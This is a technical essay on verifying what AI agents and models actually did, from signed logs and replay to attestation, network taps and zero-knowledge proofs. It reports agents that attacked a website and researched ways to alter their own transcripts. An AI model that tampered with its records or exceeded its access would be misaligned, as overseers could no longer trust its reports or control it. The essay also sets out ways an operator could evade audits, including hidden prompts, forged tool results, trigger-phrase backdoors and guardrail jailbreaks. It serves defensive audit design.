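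The auditor can't simply repeat the agent's interactions with the outside world either. A web page may have changed since the original search, and repeating a payment would send the money twice. Hosted models change too, which is why *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), a report on an open-source recorder for agents, calls rerunning an agent a new experiment, not a reproduction.

### The rule of record and replay

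Engineers worked out how to replay ordinary software long before language models. They log, in order, every value that enters the program from outside. During the replay, the program runs again from the same starting state and receives the recorded value whenever it requests something from outside. The auditor's software compares the program's requests with the logged ones but doesn't send them, so replaying a payment doesn't move any money.

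The program can recompute everything else. For an agent, the rule works out like this:

| What the agent uses | What the log needs |
|---|---|
| A search result or web page | The full text that came back |
| A file that never changes | A hash, if the auditor has a copy of the file |
| The agent's own memory | Its contents at the start, because the replay rebuilds later versions from the agent's own notes |
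| The time | Every reading of the clock |
| Random numbers | The seed |
| A reply from another agent | The reply, and a reference to that agent's own log |
| Several results requested at once | The order in which they arrived |

Such a log will contain private data. *Chronicle* (2026), a tool for testing agents against recorded runs, removes sensitive values before it saves a recording. That suits software tests, but an auditor can't check a model call if someone has redacted the applicant's name, because the model received different tokens from those in the log. The bank has to keep the full text and put only a commitment in the public log.

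### PeerReview

Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, applied record and replay to networks of computers whose owners may not trust each other. Each computer logs its inputs and outputs. Entry k has a sequence number s, a type t (such as "sent" or "received") and contents c, and a hash links it to the entry before:

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁ ‖ sₖ ‖ tₖ ‖ H(cₖ))

This is a hash chain like the one the bank could keep. PeerReview also requires the sender to attach an authenticator to every message, which is the sender's signature on the sequence number and hash of the matching log entry. The recipient logs the message and returns an authenticator for its own entry. Each side then holds signed evidence of what the other logged, so neither can later change its entry without contradicting its own signature.

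Other computers in the network act as witnesses. These witnesses do more than sign roots, because they also re-run the software:

1. A witness collects a computer's authenticators, requests the log entries between them and checks the hashes.
2. It starts a reference copy of the software from a recent snapshot of the computer's state.
3. It feeds in the recorded inputs in order.
4. It compares the outputs with the log. Any difference is evidence of a fault, and anyone else can repeat the check.

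The last step works only if the software is deterministic. Haeberlen and colleagues explain how to make ordinary programs deterministic. The snapshot includes the seed of any random number generator, and the log includes the time of each event. If several jobs run at once, the log can also record the order in which they finish. In one of their test systems, the Linux file system chose storage blocks at random, and making it deterministic required a 467-line patch.

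Replaying other computers' work takes a lot of computing power. When each file server had two other servers as witnesses, its throughput fell to about a third, because every machine also had to repeat the work of two others. During short bursts of requests, the servers almost regained their full speed by postponing the audits.

### Accountable virtual machines

Developers have to adapt each program before it can use PeerReview. *Accountable Virtual Machines* (Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues, 2010) avoids this by recording a whole virtual machine, a complete computer simulated in software. The program that runs the virtual machine, called the monitor, keeps the log, so the software inside needs no changes.

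The log uses the same kind of hash chain but holds two streams. One contains the network messages with their signatures. The other contains everything a replay can't recompute, such as clock readings and hardware interrupts, with the exact point in the program where each occurred. Incoming messages appear in both streams, and the monitor links the two copies. Without the links, a dishonest owner could hide an input by logging a genuine message and feeding the software an altered one.

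The researchers tested the system on Counterstrike, a multiplayer shooting game. The players agree on one copy of the virtual machine, which has the game installed and blocks further installation. Each player's machine keeps a log during the game, and the other players can replay that log on their own trusted copy.

The researchers downloaded 26 cheats from internet forums and found that players had to install every one inside the virtual machine, so a replay on the clean copy would diverge and expose the cheat. They ran only four of the cheats. In those games, the audits of honest players passed and the audits of the cheaters failed.

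Recording lowered the average frame rate from 158 to 137 frames per second and added about 5 milliseconds to the network round-trip time. Each player's compressed log grew by about 148 megabytes an hour. Replaying a game took roughly as long as playing it.

The auditor doesn't have to trust the monitor. If a player tampers with it, either the log won't match the authenticators that other players hold, or no correct run of the game could have produced the recorded messages. For example, a player with ten bullets can't fire eleven shots in a correct run, so replay detects the extra shot however the cheat works.

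But a player could build an aimbot (a program that aims automatically) on a separate device and feed its movements into the virtual machine as if they came from a mouse. The log would record those movements accurately, the replay would match, and the audit would miss the cheat. According to Haeberlen and colleagues, an audit counts any behaviour that some input could produce as correct, and it can't verify inputs that don't come from the network.

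### Where language models fit the pattern

An agent consists of a model and ordinary code that assembles the model's inputs and runs its tools. The old designs work well for the code, because an auditor can replay it exactly and treat any difference as a fault. In theory, they also work for the model if its weights, input, settings and seed are fixed.

The game test allowed each virtual machine only one processor core, because recording and replaying several cores at once adds far more overhead. Noise can also make the re-run choose a different token, even when nobody has cheated. Unless the bank pays for repeatable inference, the auditor therefore has to replay the code exactly but check the model's tokens statistically.

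One different token could also disrupt the rest of an agent's run. If the model originally searched for "unpaid judgments" but searches for "outstanding judgments" in the re-run, the log has no result for the new query. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), which describes a testing method for agents that use tools, warns that a fixed list of responses isn't enough if the agent makes a different call, and that the tester needs a rule for unmatched calls.

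The prefill check avoids the problem because it uses the recorded text, in which each query is already paired with its result. The check can also take little compute. If each of 50 calls adds 1,000 tokens to the context, checking them separately means processing 1,275,000 tokens. If the software never removes earlier text, the last context contains all the others, and one pass over its 50,000 tokens gives the logits for the whole run. An agent that summarises or discards old text needs extra passes.

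Many current recorders for agents don't re-run the model. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, which rebuilds an agent's state from its log. In the example run, 103 model calls and 48 tool calls produced 671 log events. During a replay, ActiveGraph looks up each model or tool request by its hash and returns the recorded answer. In strict mode, it also re-runs the agent's code and stops at the first event that differs from the log.

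This kind of replay can expose faults in the code, but not a secret line that someone adds to the request after the software has hashed it. The replay would return the answer that the line produced, and everything would match. ActiveGraph is meant to reconstruct and branch runs, so this isn't a design flaw. To look for hidden inputs, the auditor has to run the model again as part of the program under test.

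### Five steps and one altered search result

Suppose the bank replaces its single model call with an agent:

1. The model reads the application form and asks for a search of the public register of court debts.
2. The register replies, "No unpaid judgments." Before the reply reaches the model, the bank's software changes it to "Two unpaid judgments."
3. The model reads the altered reply and saves a note in its memory: "Two unpaid judgments, high risk."
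4. A second agent reads the note and recommends refusal.
5. The first model reads the recommendation and writes a refusal letter.

What the auditor finds depends mostly on whether the bank logs the register's reply before or after changing it:

| What the bank does | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| Logs the true reply, then changes it | The note in step 3 doesn't follow from the recorded input |
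| Changes the reply, then logs the false version | Every step matches |
| Logs the true reply, then replaces the entry after the run | The log no longer matches the hashes that outsiders hold |
| Logs everything correctly, but edits the note before the second agent reads it | The note that agent received differs from the one the replay produces, or, if the bank hides the edit, step 4 doesn't follow from the recorded note |
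| Repeats the search under several spellings of the name and logs only the worst result | Every step matches, unless something outside the log reveals the other searches |

In the first case, the evidence is strong. A model that has just read "No unpaid judgments" would be very unlikely to write "Two unpaid judgments", so the recorded tokens would score far below the ones the auditor's machine chooses. Agents often repeat in their notes and queries what they have read, so the auditor has more to check than a one-word decision.

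In the second case, replay finds nothing. The bank altered the input, but the log accurately records the false statement the model received, and the model responded to it as the declared model would. The forged mouse movements in the game pass an audit for the same reason. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale, and say that detecting this would take additional information, such as reports from nearby stations or a satellite image.

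An auditor who checks only part of a run can also miss the fault. Suppose a secret line in step 3 of a five-step run makes the model write a false note. Steps 4 and 5 follow correctly from that note, so an auditor who checks one step at random has a one-in-five chance of picking the faulty one. Partial checks of virtual machines have the same weakness. A fault in an unchecked stretch can permanently change the machine's state, and later stretches will look correct. Haeberlen and colleagues suggest checking a random sample plus the stretches where a fault could have lasting effects. For an agent, those would include every step that writes to memory.

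When a run involves several agents, each can keep its own log, and every message between two agents should appear in both the sender's log and the receiver's. If the two entries differ, either the message changed on the way or one of the logs is false. If the bank runs both agents, it can leave a message out of both logs. That message is then a hidden input to the agent that received it, and re-running the model may expose its effect.

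### Signatures from the source

If the register signed its replies, the bank couldn't alter one and pass it off as the register's. The signature has to cover the query, the answer and the time. Otherwise the bank could reuse an old reply, or one about somebody else. The bank logs the signed reply, and the auditor checks it with the register's public key. Haeberlen and colleagues suggested the same remedy for the game, with keyboards that sign each keystroke.

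In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs the tools signs a receipt for each call, with hashes of the tool's input and output. The model doesn't have the key, so it can't forge a receipt for a search that never took place. But the bank runs that software and holds the key, so it could sign a receipt for a false reply. The scheme also uses the same secret key to create and check signatures, so an auditor who could check a receipt could also forge one.

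*Notarized Agents* (2026) instead proposes receipts signed by the service that receives the agent's request. According to the paper, signing inside the agent's own process is the weakest arrangement in one existing design, and signing by an independent third party is still only planned there. An intermediary run by the operator can stop a faulty agent from falsifying receipts, but it doesn't protect the applicant from the operator.

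*Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) studies agents that reach a model through another company's relay, which could change the model's instructions to the agent. When the model provider signed the part of the response that the agent carries out, the agent's side rejected every altered response and no genuine ones. Signing added only 0.0167% overhead.

Some model companies already sign parts of their responses. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for example, returns an error if a required signature is missing from the next request. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems while they run, classes these signatures as authenticable by the provider but not by third parties. They help the provider recognise its own model's earlier output, whereas an auditor who doubts the provider would need a signature that outsiders can check.

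A genuine signature proves only where a reply came from. The register may be out of date, or the bank may search five registers and use only the one with a bad entry. The bank could also publish a false page on a website it controls and sign it properly.

Software often shortens a page before giving it to the model, which breaks the page's signature. The log then has to include the original page so that the auditor can check the signature and repeat the shortening. If another model shortened the page by summarizing it, the log has to include that model call too, and the auditor has to check it.

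If a source doesn't sign its responses, the auditor can ask it for its own records. A court register probably keeps a history of its entries, so the auditor could check what it would have returned on the day of the run. A news site, though, may have rewritten the page without keeping the old version.

### Changing hidden values to find their influence

Many agents also contain a router, a piece of code that decides which model or tool to use next. The bank's router might send simple applications to a small model and difficult ones to a larger, more thorough one. If it secretly used the applicant's address, people from the harbour district might always get the small model. The log would list the calls accurately and in order, but it wouldn't show why the router chose them.

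*CascadeLedger* looks for such influences with a paired test:

1. The auditor takes a run up to one of the router's decisions.
2. The auditor makes a copy with the same query, earlier results, remaining budget and random draws.
3. In the copy, the auditor changes one value that the router isn't supposed to have seen, such as the answer of a model it hasn't called yet.
4. The router makes its next decision in both versions. If the decisions differ, the hidden value influenced the router.

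The random draws in the two versions have to match one by one. Starting both from the same seed doesn't guarantee this, because one version may draw an extra random number and shift all the later ones.

The test detected 99.84% of direct hidden reads, in which the router simply used a value it shouldn't have had access to, and raised no false alarms on the clean runs. The three checkers that found nothing checked only totals such as cost and number of calls, the format of the entries, or the order, payments and budget in a single run.

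At first, the test also missed every case in which two hidden values had an effect only in combination. Suppose the router picks the small model only if the applicant lives in the harbour district and has complained about the bank before. For an applicant with neither characteristic, changing only the address or only the complaint record makes no difference, so the auditor has to change both. When the researchers added joint changes, the test detected 99.29% of these cases.

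Re-execution requires a trusted reference copy of the declared version, and it can detect an influence only if the influence changed that particular outcome. The paired test runs the bank's actual router with different hidden values, so it requires no reference copy and can detect an influence even when the influence did not change the decision in that run.

But the auditor has to guess which hidden values might matter and be able to change them. An auditor who never thinks of the complaint record won't find the rule in the example. The bank could also give the auditor a router without the rule and keep using another one for real applications. Re-running the declared router on the logged applications could still expose the substitution, because some of the real decisions would differ.

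The high detection rates come from tests with planted faults in systems that answered public benchmark questions. *CascadeLedger* also assumes the recorder is honest. If the bank controls the recorder, the auditor needs the outside commitments as well.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An agent that can run commands may be able to change files on its own machine, including the log. After OpenAI's agents attacked the website Hugging Face, the AI evaluation organisation METR wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which found that agents had researched ways to alter their own transcripts. The bank may therefore have a false log even if it is honest.

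The recorder should run outside the environment that the agent controls, as the monitor does in an accountable virtual machine. It should copy the traffic that enters and leaves the agent's machine instead of relying on the agent's account of what it did. The agent and any agents it starts must not have the signing key or permission to write to the log. NovaFabric's recorder captures the calls themselves and treats each recording as untrusted once the agent's program has run. For example, it removes any links that the program may have planted among the recorded files.

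The recorder also needs a rule for what happens when it fails. By default, if NovaFabric's recorder has an internal error, it notes the error and lets the agent continue. This suits a company that doesn't want a recording fault to stop its business, but an agent or a dishonest employee could then avoid being recorded by making the recorder fail. For loan decisions, the bank could require the agent to stop until recording works again.

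Sending hashes of the log to an outside party during the run protects the entries already made. If each request to the court register carries a signed hash of the log so far, as messages do in PeerReview, the register holds evidence of the earlier steps before it replies. An agent that later gains access to the log can't rewrite those steps unnoticed. It could still write false entries from then on, so the recorder still needs to be out of the agent's reach.

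## Levels of guarantee, from a signed log to a proof

A bank that wants to reassure its regulator can offer anything from an ordinary log file, which requires the most trust in the bank, to a mathematical proof, which requires the least. This order is approximate, because some options protect against different things. For example, a device that copies network traffic can reveal a call that nobody logged, while a proof covers only the calls that the bank chooses to prove.

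### Logs that nobody re-runs

With an ordinary log, the bank's software writes each prompt and answer to a database that the bank controls. This costs almost nothing and helps engineers find honest mistakes. It might also catch an employee who adds the secret line about the harbour district and forgets that the software logs it. But anyone who can edit the database can delete the line, so the regulator has to trust everyone with that access.

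Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems can automatically record events throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system operates. It doesn't mention hashes, seeds or re-execution, so an ordinary log would probably satisfy it. In most cases companies have to keep the logs for at least six months. The EU has postponed the start date for most high-risk systems, which was originally August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk and fall under the earlier date.

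A signed append-only log stops the bank from changing an entry once outsiders hold the root. The regulator no longer has to trust the database administrators, but must trust that enough of the witnesses are honest. The bank can still enter a false prompt. The log needs negligible computation, and most of the effort goes into finding independent witnesses and keeping them online.

If the bank also has to log each input before the call, it can't write an entry to fit an answer it has already seen. This adds a short wait while an outsider confirms receipt of the hash. Nobody tests the entry, so a false prompt logged on time still looks like a true one. The early entry is useful mainly because it commits the bank to a claim. If a whistleblower produces the secret line two years later, the bank can't pretend it had declared the line all along.

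### Who can re-run a closed model

Testing an entry requires the model's weights and the exact input. Anyone with enough hardware can test one if the model is open and the prompt is public. Many companies keep their weights and prompts secret, so the applicant can't check the letter and an auditor needs the company's cooperation.

Tests from outside are a poor substitute. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to distinguish text by four models from text by versions of the same models with compressed weights, but the classifiers were right only about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model to identify itself doesn't work well either, because a system prompt can change the answer. When other companies' models were told in a system prompt that they were Meta's LLaMA, they identified themselves correctly much less often. Four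 of the 11 services the team compared in March 2025 returned no token probabilities, which rules out tests that need them.

The re-run therefore usually has to take place where the weights already are, as it would on the isolated verification server that Rinberg and colleagues propose. The server helps only if the people who edit the prompts can't also change it, so it needs separate staff and passwords.

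Such a server can catch an employee or intruder who adds a line to the prompt, as long as the bank can't choose the seed. But the regulator still has to trust the bank's management, which can order the server's staff to leave out a failed check.

An outside auditor removes that dependence, but the bank may rig the machine for the re-run if it supplies it, and an auditor who brings their own machine may use it to copy the weights and the customers' data. Most banks and regulators could probably settle this with a contract, a locked room in the bank's building, and a rule that the auditor leaves with only a one-page result. Companies or governments that expect the other side to spy on them need more protection.

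### An air-gapped facility with inspected exits

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, designs such protection for a treaty between rival states. The 2026 working draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The re-runs take place in an air-gapped facility, which has no ordinary network connection to the outside, within the operator's own data centre:

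1. The operator, the verifier and a third party each install a small group of computers, with hardware and software from different suppliers.
2. The verifier sends in the hashes of the records it wants to check, through a link that physically carries signals in only one direction. The operator supplies the data behind those hashes.
3. Each group of computers checks the hashes, re-runs the model and reaches its own verdict.
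4. Optical splitters copy every output so that the parties can compare them. If the verdicts differ, nothing leaves the facility and an investigation starts.
5. If the verdicts agree, the result leaves through the operator's gateway, which converts the light signal to electricity and back and can change its timing. This removes any message hidden in the signal itself. The verifier gets a copy of what the gateway sends, to make sure the operator hasn't altered it.

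The result can be as short as the hashes the verifier asked about, which leaves little room to leak other information. A rigged computer could still leak one bit by returning a different result from the others, so the parties have to agree in advance on how many faults they will tolerate.

No government can easily build a fast AI chip that it fully trusts. Cankaya therefore divides the work between an ordinary GPU and a small, simple computer that the verifier does trust. The small computer sends the GPU the recorded input and compares the GPU's output with the recorded output. It keeps the recorded output from the GPU so that a tampered GPU can't fake a match.

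The verdicts can agree only if rounding doesn't make the computers' results differ. Cankaya would have the operator record the type of chip, the exact weights, how the model was split among chips, the software versions, and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes while the model is running. With this information, a software emulator can repeat the original order of additions on different hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated this for Qwen3 4B, a small open model, but has not yet optimised the emulator for speed.

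### Attestation by trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment lets the operator's own server supply evidence of which code it is running. This process, attestation, works roughly as follows:

1. When the protected machine starts, the processor hashes the first program it loads. Each program then hashes the next one before starting it.
2. The auditor sends a random number, so that the bank can't reuse an old report.
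3. The processor signs a report containing the hashes and the random number, using a key that the manufacturer has certified.
4. If the GPU also supports attestation, it produces its own report and sets up an encrypted connection to the processor.
5. The auditor checks the signatures and compares the hashes with those of code that someone has inspected.

Attestation can't detect a hidden prompt unless it covers the code that builds the prompt. Suppose the attested server only runs the model, and another of the bank's servers builds the prompt. The second server can add the secret line, and the attested server will still produce a valid report. To prevent this, the measured code has to contain the declared prompt, accept no outside input except the application form, and sign the answer together with a hash of the form.

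*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) applies this idea to whole agents. Its system, Omega, treats prompts, models and adapters as untrusted until it has measured them and included their hashes in the agent's attested identity. Omega also links each agent output to its input and context in a tamper-evident log.

Attesting only part of a system can mislead people. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, 2026) describes a way to prove that a named guardrail, a program that screens an agent's behaviour, ran before a response, while keeping the agent private. Jin warns that a malicious developer could jailbreak the guardrail by feeding it text that makes it approve what it should block. Users who saw the valid proof would then wrongly feel safe.

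The measured code may also give the operator a way in. The website *Is private inference real yet?* checks the attestation reports of several commercial services every day. It gave one service a lower grade because its software failed a rule against backdoors and debugging access.

The protection slows a system less than a mathematical proof does, according to Cai and colleagues, but there is still some slowdown. Bodea and colleagues found that a protected virtual machine took about 18 seconds to start and made 28% fewer random reads from storage per second than an ordinary one. They report that Omega performs as well as an unprotected system. It saves time by running many agents in one protected machine and measuring again only the parts that change.

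Attestation is vulnerable because it depends on a secret key inside a machine that the suspect owns. In autumn 2025, researchers published two attacks that show what someone with physical access can do. Battering RAM uses a device costing about $50 that sits between the processor and its memory. The device behaves normally while the machine starts, but later redirects memory accesses to bypass both Intel's and AMD's protections. TEE.fail uses equipment costing under $1,000 to record the encrypted traffic between the processor and newer DDR5 memory. The researchers extracted attestation keys this way and used them to make AI work appear to be running under NVIDIA's protection when it wasn't.

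Intel and AMD don't promise protection against physical attacks of this kind, and Bodea and colleagues exclude them too. That makes sense for a customer who fears a hacker or a curious administrator at a cloud company. But the bank owns its servers and can open them at any time. With a stolen key, it could attest that it ran the declared prompt while running a different one.

An auditor can reduce this risk by combining attestation with re-execution. Even if a bank forged an attestation report, the auditor could still check whether the declared prompt and the committed seed could have produced the bank's answer.

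### Capturing the network traffic

All these methods rely on the operator's software to write the log, or on a chip inside the operator's server to vouch for that software. Cankaya instead gets the evidence from network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable. The tap sits on the connection between a group of AI servers and the rest of the network:

1. The tap hashes groups of data packets as they pass in either direction. It can't be reprogrammed and doesn't interpret the data.
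2. Only the hashes go to the verifier. The operator receives the same hashes and recalculates them from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap isn't sending anything else.
3. The operator keeps the traffic, or a way to reproduce it, and lists which hashes belong to which request.
4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the operator has to bring the matching data into the air-gapped facility.
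5. The computers there reassemble the requests and re-run the model.

If the operator can't supply data that matches a hash, it fails the check immediately. If the re-run gives a different answer, the parties investigate, since the cause could be a technical fault.

How much a tap reveals about a hidden prompt depends on where the tap is placed. If the bank assembles the prompt on an office computer and sends it through the tap to the AI servers, the tap hashes the whole prompt, including the secret line. The bank then has to show the line to the auditor's computers or fail the check. If the program that assembles the prompt runs behind the tap, the tap captures only the application form. The secret line must have passed through the tap earlier, perhaps months before in a software update, but the auditor is unlikely to pick that moment at random. The re-run can still expose the line, because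 it tests whether the form and the declared prompt account for the answer.

Taps are better than ordinary logs at revealing omitted calls. A second copy of the model behind the tap can't receive forms or return letters without leaving hashes that the bank has to account for. But the bank could run the copy on servers without a tap, or communicate with the monitored ones through side channels such as radio signals or the power supply. Cankaya thinks keeping these channels below a few kilobits per second is much more realistic than eliminating them. This would make it hard to run large amounts of undeclared work, but 30 words of plain text take up only about 1.5 kilobits, and a loan decision only one bit.

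Cankaya argues that perfect security isn't necessary, because states that break a treaty want to keep the violation secret and a single detection could expose them. If a check always catches a false record when it examines one, 3,000 random checks without a failure give 95% confidence that no more than 0.1% of the records are false. The bank could still have about ten false letters among the month's 12,000.

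The design also needs guards, cameras, sensors and regular inspections of the cables. Cankaya's target is for the additional equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. Network taps and one-way links already exist, but nobody has built the complete system. Cankaya asks outside experts to find mistakes in the draft.

### Six layers of verification

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper led by researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, combine technical methods with evidence from people. Drawing on 18 expert interviews, they describe six largely independent ways for states to check how other states use AI chips:

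- security features in the chips, including attestation
- network taps
- analog sensors, such as power meters, which help show whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips did
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

Baker and colleagues think each layer could verify compliance by itself if states fully developed it. At present, states could probably get around the three technical layers, and the group says substantial research is needed to change this. The layers that depend on people could be ready sooner, but their effectiveness is harder to predict. For example, an interview helps only if the people involved can't lie convincingly.

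The paper concerns thousands of chips running for months, so some of its methods don't work for a single secret line. A power meter might reveal a second copy of the model running day and night, but 30 extra words would change electricity use too little to notice. Whistleblowers are more useful here, because somebody wrote the secret line and colleagues may have seen it.

Using several layers also protects against different kinds of cheating. Re-execution checks the calls that the bank has declared, while taps, sensors and staff can reveal calls that it hasn't. To hide a large undeclared system, an operator would have to defeat all of them at once.

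### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

With a cryptographic proof, the bank does the checking calculation itself and convinces others that it did so correctly. The verifier doesn't need the weights, and trusts mathematical assumptions instead of a chip or an inspector. In outline, the bank:

1. publishes a commitment to the weights
2. runs the model in whole-number arithmetic and records the intermediate values, which have to satisfy a fixed set of equations
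3. commits to all these values
4. hashes the commitments to get random challenges, which determine how the verifier will test the equations
5. answers the challenges in a proof that anyone can check

A few random tests are enough because two different polynomials of degree 1,000 can have the same value at no more than 1,000 points. Suppose one polynomial represents the correct result and another the bank's false one. If the verifier compares them at a point chosen at random from 2¹²⁴ possibilities, the false result passes with a probability of less than one in 10³⁴. The bank can't prepare for that point because it learns it only after committing to its values.

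A proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing except that the statement is true. The bank could use such a proof to show that a particular model wrote the letter, without disclosing the model's weights.

Until recently, this was far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. An earlier system, zkLLM, took 986 seconds to prepare its commitments and 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Cankaya notes that this pass covered 2,048 tokens. As in an ordinary re-run, the prover can process the finished text in one pass, so it doesn't need a separate proof for every token. Proving each token separately would take 18 days for a 2,000-token answer, plus 23 days for the commitments.

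Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. Anthropic built one of them, FlashProve, with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare (Help Net Security, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents the other. The table gives the developers' own measurements.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion used per token | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
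| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | About 44 tokens per second |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one processor core |
| GPU time compared with ordinary inference | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
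| Checks seeded sampling | No | Yes |

The figures for GPU time have different baselines. Anthropic compared FlashProve with vLLM, while Solberg compared Sable with his own program for running the integer version of the model. In an older result on the same model as FlashProve, the VerInf system took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve processes that many in about nine seconds. The start-up Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens per second with another model but hasn't published its code. It labels its benchmarks as alpha results, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*.

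A small operator can already afford this. Solberg estimates that proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. If the bank used Qwen2.5-32B, one GPU could prove a month's 12,000 letters in about 13 days for roughly $770, and the proofs would take up 1.7 terabytes. A service with millions of users couldn't afford to prove every request, which would multiply its computing costs by 40 or more, but it could prove a random sample. Cankaya calculates that even at zkLLM's old speed, a company with 200,000 GPUs could use 100 of them to prove about 11,000 requests a day. If every proof succeeded, this would show with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules.

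Sable isn't zero-knowledge, so it suits open models. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs of this kind would leak a closed model's weights, a number the bank would reach in less than two months. FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's architecture. Infobae reports Anthropic's warning that the time taken to produce a proof might also leak information about the weights.

Both systems prove the computation of an integer version of the model, so the operator has to use that version to write its answers. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same top token as the ordinary model at only 86.3% of positions. The difference may matter less in practice than this figure suggests, since the integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within two percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. But an operator can't simply prove answers that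 its existing software has already written. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that none of 192 ordinary Llama replies matched FlashProve's integer model at every position. FlashProve can apply a looser standard, but then a valid proof no longer shows how the model produced the text.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) replaces a proof of the whole run with a spot check. The provider commits to all the intermediate values of a run and opens only those along a path through the network. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove a run of Llama-2-7B. However, the provider has to disclose some of the weights, and the check gives less assurance than a full proof because it could miss a fault elsewhere in the network.

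**Proofs and hidden prompts.** A proof rules out a hidden input only if its statement specifies the whole input. If the applicant can see the complete prompt, the check is simple, because adding the secret line would change the input and the proof would fail. If the bank's prompt is private, the statement has to combine the applicant's form with a commitment to the prompt. The proof then shows that the letter follows from the form and the committed prompt. If the commitment is the same for every applicant, the proofs also show that they all got the same prompt. They don't show whether the prompt is fair, so an auditor still has to read it.

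Song, an independent researcher, claims that FlashProve-Next can produce such proofs for closed models with hidden prompts, without changing how the company runs them. The largest complete example in the paper's summary took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Song says part of the argument that the proof hides its private data is unfinished.

The verifier also has to know what a proof covers. By default, FlashProve checks only one token of a reply, and even when it checks every token, it accepts a reply that someone has cut short as complete. Sable checks every token and where the model stopped. Ticong adds that customers have to get the model's commitment from an independent source, because a company could otherwise supply a valid proof for the wrong model.

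The software may contain errors even if the mathematics is right. Anthropic's team used a computer to check the proofs behind FlashProve's protocol, but according to Help Net Security, the team does not guarantee that the paper, the checked protocol and the program all match.

### Behaviour trained into the weights

Suppose that instead of adding a secret line, the bank trains its model on thousands of examples in which applicants from the harbour district get refusals, and then commits to the resulting weights. The logged prompt is complete, the re-run matches, the attestation report names the right file, and a zero-knowledge proof passes. All these checks correctly show that the committed model produced the letter from the recorded input, but they don't detect the unfair rule because it is part of the model.

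To detect it, the auditor would have to examine how the bank trained the model or how the model behaves. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang say that no technical method for verifying training exists yet, which is one reason rules based on training still rely on what companies report. Cankaya lists hidden backdoors as an open problem and asks whether random probing could at least deter them. A regulator can still submit pairs of applications that differ only in the address. It can also require approval for each new set of weights, so the bank can't retrain the model unnoticed.

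A recorded input can also be complete and still mislead the auditor. The bank could train the model to refuse harbour applicants whenever the prompt contains the phrase "policy reference 7B", and include that phrase in the declared prompt. The auditor would see every word the model received but wouldn't know what the phrase did. They could test this by deleting the phrase and re-running a few hundred applications to see whether the decisions changed, but only if they already suspected it. Re-execution can't detect a false fact in the recorded input either, such as the altered reply from the court register.

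A re-run can, however, expose changes that the operator makes while the model is running, as it can a hidden prompt. The bank might secretly load an adapter or use a steering vector. A steering vector is a list of numbers that the software adds to the model's activations in one or more layers, for example to make refusals more likely. In both cases, the declared weights alone produce different logits from those of the altered model, so a re-run can reveal the change if it affects enough tokens or a decisive one.

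Whether a re-run can detect an adapter depends on when the bank adds it. If the bank secretly loads the adapter at run time, the re-run uses the declared weights without it and may find mismatches. If the bank instead merges it into the weights before committing to them, the re-run includes it and everything matches.

### The levels compared

The entries under "What it rules out" assume that the people and devices in the next column are trustworthy.

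| Level | What it rules out | Whom or what one must trust | What still passes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log | Nothing deliberate | Everyone who can edit the log | Deleted lines and false entries | Almost nothing |
| Signed append-only log | Changes to old entries | The operator to write true entries, and enough of the witnesses | Entries that were false from the start | Little computing, plus independent witnesses |
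| Log fixed before each call | Writing the entry to fit a known answer | The same people | False entries made on time | A short delay for each call |
| Committed seed and the operator's own verification server | Most hidden inputs from an employee or intruder that clearly change the output | The operator's management and the server's staff | Anything management conceals | Less than 3% more computing to audit 5% of calls in the loan example |
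| Audits by an outsider | Most hidden inputs that clearly change the output often enough for a sample to find them | The auditor and the source of the seed | Rare triggers, changes within honest noise, and unlogged calls | Similar computing, plus a secure place to work |
| Trusted hardware | Hidden inputs, if the measured code builds the whole prompt | The chip maker, and anyone with physical access | Text added before the measured code, and physical attacks | Little loss of speed in Omega's tests, plus hardware that supports attestation |
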